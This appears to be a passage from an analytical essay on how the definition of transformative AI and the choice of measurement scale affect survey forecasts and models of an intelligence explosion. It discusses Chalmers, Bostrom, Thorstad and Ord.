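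The opposite case is AI that matches people at most things without causing explosive growth. A survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) included a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI can do years of research in days, produce prize-winning books and music, and act as independently as a chief executive. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. If it happened, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 61.9% now to 59.3%.

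Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that the fastest scenarios could raise economic growth to levels not seen since the Second World War. Even at the height of the war, American output grew by less than 20% a year, so such growth would be well short of the 30% threshold. The respondents may be too cautious, and a system that arrived shortly before 2030 would have had little time to change the economy. But their answers show that someone can, without contradiction, expect extremely capable AI by a certain date but not explosive growth by then.

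### A threshold set by capability

The main alternative sets the threshold by what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Karnofsky moved towards this in a second, more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways.

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
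- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, as a technology for surveillance or autonomous weapons, for example.

The first way depends partly on history and the third depends on it entirely, but the second tests ability and cost. Karnofsky thinks anything that meets the detailed definition would quite likely meet the original one, though neither strictly implies the other. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, also uses half of all economically useful work as its threshold. But it requires AI to transform society by *replacing* people in that work, so a system that could do the work but that nobody used would not qualify.

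The year 2016 matters because when machines take over some jobs, people move to others, so a test based on whatever jobs people currently have would become harder with each success. Machines now do most of the work that farm labourers once did, yet most adults still work.

Half of all jobs and half of all wages can also be very different amounts of work. In a hypothetical world of 100 workers, 60 earn $2,000 a year and 40 earn $40,000. An AI that could do only the 60 low-paid jobs would pass the test for jobs, though those jobs account for 7% of wages. To pass the test for wages, an AI would need to do only 22 of the high-paid jobs.

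A system could pass either test without having an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Suppose AI does half of all work for nothing, and people move to the other half. If no kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, output can at most double, which would take about 23 years anyway at 3% annual growth. The effect could be much larger if cheap AI labour also speeds up research, or if some kinds of work can substitute for others. A capability threshold avoids the problem of late effects, but forecasters still need a separate theory of how the economy would respond.

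### What the choice does to the dates

The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

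AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports dates of 2042 and 2098, based on responses from 1,580 researchers.

| Year of survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
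| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

A gap of this size is strange, because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. One difference is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that researchers who forecast the automation of all occupations first gave dates for four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job probably leads people to choose a later date.

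The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer, even though the definition stayed the same. Half of the researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance that machines would be able to do so by certain fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

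Surveys have used the same name for different thresholds. In an earlier survey that Karnofsky cites, "high-level machine intelligence" meant a system that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the AI Impacts surveys, it means a system that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher standard. Plotting the earlier and later results on one graph would make this difference in definition look like a change in opinion.

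Recent forecasts of AGI have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median year given was 2050.

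Because of this condition, someone who held both median views would give the AI only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, and the chance would reach 50% at a later date.

As of July 2026, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" on the website Metaculus was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a fixed list of tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Metaculus's date for the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests that include assembling a model car, was October 2032. The 22-year gap between August 2028 and 2050 is partly due to definitions, because the two dates refer to very different achievements, but the dates also come from different groups of forecasters.

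### Definition or opinion?

The effects of definition and opinion on people's answers are easier to separate when only one of them changes. If similar people answer two different questions, their answers differ mostly because of the questions. If different people answer the same question, or similar people answer it in different years, the difference comes mostly from their opinions.

| What changes | Forecasts compared | 50% dates | Gap in years |
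|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks or occupations | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 and 2116 | 69 |
| Form of the answer | AI Impacts, 2023, all tasks | about 2040 and 2057 | 17 |
| Difficulty of the tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 and 2032 | 4 |
| Year of the survey | AI Impacts, all tasks, 2016 and 2024 | 2061 and 2042 | 19 |
| Group of forecasters | Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters, on condition that the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | 2050 and 2047 | 3 |

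Eight years of progress, including the release of ChatGPT, brought the AI Impacts forecast for all tasks forward by 19 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 2023 forecast by more than three times as much. These comparisons don't perfectly separate the effect of progress from the effect of the question, because the people in each comparison were not identical. The 2024 survey may also include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts samples.

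Some forecasting questions define an outcome partly by people's opinions of it. On the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question, a panelist who expects AGI in 2035 could still give a later date, because the other panelists might be slow to agree that it had arrived. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a similar problem with an earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute reported those shares as probabilities. A panelist who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25%. A panelist who sees a one-in-four chance that everybody will choose it would give the same answer, but only this second panelist is unsure about what AI will be able to do.

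People can also disagree about AI that already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3% said that AGI was already here and 5.9% said the same of superintelligence. The same people answered both questions, so the difference between the two figures comes from the threshold. The disagreement over AGI is probably also partly about the threshold, because the poll's definition refers to a well-trained person and a wide range of intellectual tasks, and researchers who have used the same systems can differ on how well trained the person must be and how wide the range.

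By contrast, AI company staff and the public seem to differ mostly in opinion. In August 2026, 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. "Nobel-level" is vague, but the two groups probably don't understand it differently enough to explain the 52-point gap.

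Two people who give different dates for transformative AI can find out why by discussing a specific scenario. Suppose that in 2040 AI does half of all office work and the world economy grows by 6%. If only one of them would call that transformative, they disagree at least partly about what the word means. If they agree on what to call it but not on whether it will happen by 2040, they disagree about the future of AI.

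## How does the choice of scale change forecasts of an intelligence explosion?

Forecasts of very large gains in machine intelligence usually rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

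Good's premises give only a ranking of machines, with each better than the one before. A ranking is not enough to support his conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, because an endless series of better machines could stay just ahead of people. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than a person, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, and each further percentage gain is half the last. No machine will ever be more than about 21% ahead of the person.

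### Proportionate gains

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds a premise that rules out such a series. His "proportionality thesis" holds that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine can design another that is 10% more intelligent, the new machine can also design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so can every machine after that. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. With gains of 10% per generation, machines would reach that threshold in 49 generations and a thousand times human intelligence in 73.

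Calling an increase in intelligence "proportionate" assumes a scale for measuring it. Suppose every machine can design another that is ten times as strong, and that strength has a true zero, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Two machines, X and Y, then compare as follows.

| | Machine X | Machine Y | Y compared with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own strength | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Strength of the best machine it can design | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 times |
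| Logarithm of own strength | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| Logarithm of the strength it can design | 3 | 5 | 1.67 times |

The proportionality thesis is true when ability is measured by strength, because a hundredfold gain in ability brings a hundredfold gain in design ability. It is false for the same machines on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a machine's ability raises its design ability by only two-thirds. The machines can still build better successors indefinitely, so the thesis can fail on a particular scale without preventing an explosion.

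Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. He answers that we should use only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But intuitions about such distances differ greatly. Yudkowsky and Alexander, for example, could not agree even on how far Einstein is from an ordinary person.

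Chalmers's argument can also be made without the word "intelligence". It needs only two abilities. The first, *G*, amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more *G* is proportionately better at creating systems with *G*. Programming might be such an ability. The second, *H*, is an ability that we care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it rises when *G* rises far enough. If we can build a system with more *G* than we have, *G* will explode and *H* will rise too, unless something stops the process.

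This version doesn't require a definition of general intelligence, but *G* still needs a ratio scale, because design ability has to rise in proportion to it. *H* doesn't need one, because the argument requires only that enough *G* can produce any level of *H*, which remains true if we replace either measure with its logarithm. The drawback is that an explosion in programming ability might do little to raise other abilities. Chalmers calls it an open question how strongly such abilities correlate, though he suspects that enough of them do.

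His evidence for proportionate gains is that small differences in design ability can have large results. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the early history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that gains would stay proportionate through many generations. Thorstad also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, but neither side can show whether it was small or large without a scale of design ability.

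### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom describes the speed of an explosion with a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power here means the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, not Yudkowsky's measure in bits. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If AI does the design work, optimisation power may be proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If it is, and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

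Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls in proportion to 1/*I*. Intelligence then grows hyperbolically, approaching infinity as a definite date nears. In his example, according to Thorstad, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity as the time nears 18 months.

Recalcitrance is effort per unit of intelligence, so it changes with the unit. Suppose a second forecaster measures intelligence as *L*, the natural logarithm of *I*, but agrees with the first about how much design work each machine does.

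| Growth of *I* | Recalcitrance per unit of *I* | Recalcitrance per unit of *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | Rises in proportion to *I* |
| Hyperbolic | Falls as 1/*I* | Constant |

In the exponential case, a forecaster who uses *I* and one who uses *L* predict the same machines on the same dates, but the first finds that improvement stays equally difficult and the second finds that it keeps getting harder.

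Thorstad thinks that growth of either kind is unlikely to last. He argues that sustained growth of this sort is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and that energy, money and the size of atoms limit what hardware can do. Good ideas also get harder to find. For example, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that people often extrapolate fast growth too far, as in a 1960 model of hyperbolic population growth that predicted an infinite population by 2026.

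Thorstad's objections about slow steps and physical limits do not depend on the choice of scale, because a process that has stopped shows no growth on any scale. Another of his objections, about how intelligence relates to hardware, does depend on it. He points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent over that period, which he thinks many readers will find implausible. He also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil.

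The chess and Go results are weak evidence because Elo is a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in rating mean exponential growth in playing strength. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures that show exponential improvement. METR's time horizon, published the following year, shows it, but the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in nearly a straight line over much the same period. Because forecasters can find measures of either kind, the shape of a curve alone is little help in predicting an intelligence explosion.

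Scale also matters in Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom over Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom supposes that computing systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, which would mean that recalcitrance has been falling as 1/*I*. Thorstad replies that the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

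The research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold over 43 years. If transistor counts double every two years, they rise about three-million-fold in that time, so the research needed to add one more transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense (the effort needed per unit of added intelligence) fell almost as fast as he assumed, but if every doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, it rose 18-fold.

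The choice of scale changes the forecast because design effort is proportional to intelligence in Bostrom's model. A machine with a thousand times as many transistors would do a thousand times as much design work if intelligence is measured by the number of transistors. If it is measured by the number of doublings, the machine would have only ten more units of intelligence and do only ten more units of design work. Choosing between these predictions would require measuring how much useful research the better machine does.

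### What survives a change of scale

Ord works out which claims about an explosion depend on the measure. He starts with a capability, *A*, that improves at a rate proportional to its current level:

$$\dot{A} = kA$$

The solution is exponential growth. Now let *B* be the natural logarithm of *A*. A small increase in *A* raises *B* by that increase divided by *A*, so

$$\dot{B} = \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k$$

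*B* therefore grows by the same amount every year. If research spending grows exponentially over the same period, each further unit of *B* costs more than the last, so someone who uses *B* will report diminishing returns, while someone who uses *A* can describe the same history as exponential progress.

Faster growth rates behave as follows, with *k* set to 1.

| Rule for *A* | Growth of *A* | Growth of log *A* | Infinite at a finite date? |
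|---|---|---|---|
| $\dot{A} = A$ | Exponential | Linear | Neither |
| $\dot{A} = A \log A$ | Faster than exponential | Exponential | Neither |
| $\dot{A} = A^2$ | Hyperbolic | Faster than exponential | Both, on the same date |

The middle row shows that a measure can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not. But if a measure goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too, as the last row shows.

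Logarithms grow slowly, but the logarithm of a quantity that grows hyperbolically goes to infinity at the same time as the quantity. For example, if *A* starts at 1 and follows the curve 10/(10 − *t*), where *t* is the time in months, both *A* and its logarithm go to infinity as *t* approaches 10.

| Month | *A* | Base-10 logarithm of *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2 |
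| 9.99 | 1,000 | 3 |

Each one-unit increase on the logarithmic scale takes a tenth as long as the previous one. Infinitely many of these increases occur before month 10, so the logarithm also passes every finite level by then.

In general, if *A* improves at the rate *f*(*A*), the time it takes to climb from its starting level to infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

*A* reaches infinity in finite time if *f*(*A*) is always positive and this integral is finite. Changing from *A* to its logarithm gives each level a new number but doesn't change how many months it takes to get from one level to another.

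Ord's result holds only for measures he calls "similar", meaning that if either one grows without bound, the other does too. Related measures are not always similar, since one can go to infinity while the other stays finite. Mean time between failures, for example, can become infinite when accuracy reaches 100%. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence can never exceed 1, however fast a system improves, while a score in bits of Levin complexity has no upper limit. The choice of which kind of measure represents intelligence remains open.

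The result also helps little in forecasting a thousandfold gain. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite, and many kinds of growth can reach a finite gain of a thousandfold. Suppose a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after that, and so on. It will be about 1,700 times as high after 14 months, but it will remain finite at every later date.

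### A quantity measured in months

AI systems improve in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each new version before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", an important quantity in the analysis and one whose unit everybody accepts. If no round can be shorter than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and capability will still be finite at the end of the year, however much each round adds.

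Small gains in each round of improvement can be enough for an intelligence explosion if the rounds keep getting shorter. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs take over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the AIs' speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. With the same round lengths, capability would also reach infinity in four years if each round added only a fixed amount.

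Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Some improvements, such as a change to the software around a model, take seconds, while new methods of making chips can take decades. He expects that growth could be faster than exponential for a while, as AI shortens each generation, and then settle into exponential growth at a faster rate than before, until it levels off. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the measure used, but whether generations are getting shorter does not. He therefore suggests that leading AI companies may need to report their generation times, especially for the main phases of training.

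### Efficiency as a stand-in for intelligence

Economists who model AI research often let *A* stand for computational efficiency, because efficiency has a unit and a true zero. A new program that does the same work with half the computation is twice as efficient. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) contrasts such gains with ChatGPT, which OpenAI created by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold useful conversations and giving it a simple interface. ChatGPT was clearly better for most users, but there is no obvious way to quantify how much better.

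Ord shows how the feedback works in such a model. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is *C* × *A*, the computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. Putting this into Jones's equation for technological progress gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With computing power held constant, efficiency goes to infinity in finite time if λ, the benefit from extra researchers, is greater than β, the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

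*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between fields of research, and between research and the economy that pays for it. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, meaning growth to infinity, within six years.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how people use past data to judge whether the simplest version of the loop would explode. They compare the growth of "intelligence" with the growth of research inputs, and an explosion looks likely if intelligence has grown faster. "Intelligence" here means the quality of algorithms, specifically how many AI researchers the same computers can run.

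Eth and Davidson make the same comparison using *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. In their illustration, the first doubling after AI takes over all AI research takes a month. The time needed for a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, would then vary greatly with *r*.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
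|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 4½ years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | less than 3 months |

The threshold value of *r* between progress slowing down and speeding up is 1 only because of how the model measures software. In the model, software doubles when the same computers can do twice as much research work. If someone measured software by the square of that quantity, every old doubling would count as two, and an *r* of 0.7 would become 1.4 even though progress would still be slowing down.

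Eth and Davidson also want to include improvements in ability, which they think matter more than improvements in efficiency. They count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. This converts ability into an equivalent number of workers, which is useful for predicting how fast research will go, but it gives no finite number for a task that the old copies couldn't do, however many were running. They concede that the unit is less clear before AI can do all the research itself.

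### What a thousandfold gain in efficiency would do

Ord says that a model in which *A* is efficiency describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that an actual intelligence explosion still needs to be modelled. But he treats the model as something of a lower bound, because at every point AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably combines both kinds of improvement. This reasoning seems right if the rest of the model is right, but the forecast could still be wrong because of mistakes about λ, β or how long each round takes.

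If AI runs a thousand times as efficiently, a company can run a thousand times as many copies on the same computers, but each copy is no more capable. How much more research they do depends on how much they duplicate one another's work, which λ measures. It also depends on how efficient the first copies were. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first AI able to do all AI research has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought. A thousandfold gain would then only bring each copy close to the speed of one expert.

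A thousandfold gain in training efficiency can come with a much smaller gain in running efficiency. Suppose developers get the same performance from a model with 1/32 as many parameters. By the rule in the Chinchilla paper, this model also needs only about 1/32 as much training text. Training it therefore takes about a thousandth of the computation, but running each copy takes 1/32, so the developers can run only 32 times as many copies with the same computing power.

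The company could instead use the gain to train a more capable model. According to the estimate behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would improve a model by slightly more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. Efficiency could in theory increase without limit and still not produce a system that is better than people at everything.

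### Years of progress as a unit

Another substitute for a unit of intelligence is the amount of progress that AI made in a typical recent year. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use this measure in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Each year of progress includes gains from both software and computing power, but the explosion would achieve that much progress through software alone.

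Measuring growth in years of progress at today's rate makes some enormous factors easier to understand. Eth and Davidson estimate very roughly that AI capacity now doubles about six times a year. They imagine a case where AI takes over its own research, the first doubling takes three days, and later doublings gradually slow down. Capacity would double about 30 times in the first year, a billionfold increase, or five years of progress at today's rate. Few people can picture a billionfold increase, but those who followed AI from 2021 to 2026 have some idea of what five years of progress can mean.

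By the same estimate, a thousandfold gain is about a year and eight months of progress. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the slower rate used earlier, it is about two years and seven months. The number of years depends on which quantity has to grow a thousandfold and how fast it has been growing.

A ranking of systems is enough to measure past progress in years. If AI research had followed the same path from 2023 to 2026 in one year instead of three, anyone who could rank the systems could tell by checking that the same levels arrived in a third of the time. But to say that a new system leads the best system of 2026 by as much as the 2026 system leads the best of 2023, a forecaster has to compare the sizes of two gaps, which takes more than a ranking.

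Future progress is harder to count in years "at the recent rate". Suppose a measure goes from 1 to 10 to 100 in successive years. Another year at that rate takes it to 1,000 if the rate is a factor of ten, but to 190 if the rate is the last year's gain of 90. Davidson and Houlden's forecast therefore needs an assumption about how progress would have continued without the explosion. In Ord's simplest case, the path *A*(*t*) becomes *A*(10*t*), so AI makes a decade of human progress every year. If people agree on the original path, this tenfold speed-up means the same thing on every scale.

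### Forecasts that need a ratio scale

The different forecasts of an explosion make different demands on a scale.

| Forecast | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI will be better than the best human at AI research by a certain year | An order |
| AI will make ten years of progress in one | An order and an agreed path for progress at the old speed |
| Capability will go to infinity by a certain date | An order and agreement on which measures have no upper limit |
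| Each year's gain will be larger than the last | An interval scale |
| Growth will be faster than exponential | A ratio scale |
| AI will be a thousand times as efficient, or as intelligent | A ratio scale |

A forecast that AI progress will "accelerate" can fit several of these rows. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* examines when a feedback loop makes growth speed up. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the amount a quantity gains each year, from relative growth, the percentage it gains. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms, so if a forecaster predicts acceleration without specifying which kind, the same history could make the forecast right or wrong.

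The choice of scale also matters for rules meant to control an explosion. Ord mentions enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability, and speed limits on how much capability can increase in a month. A pause when AI can do the work of a company's best researcher requires only a ranking of capability levels, but a speed limit requires a unit, and the choice of unit greatly changes how much growth is allowed. A limit of 10% a month on METR's time horizon would allow a system to gain about 0.6 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the formula that links the two. A limit of 10% a month on the index would allow GPT-6 Astra's successor to gain nearly 17 points in the first month, equivalent to a 14-fold increase in the time horizon.
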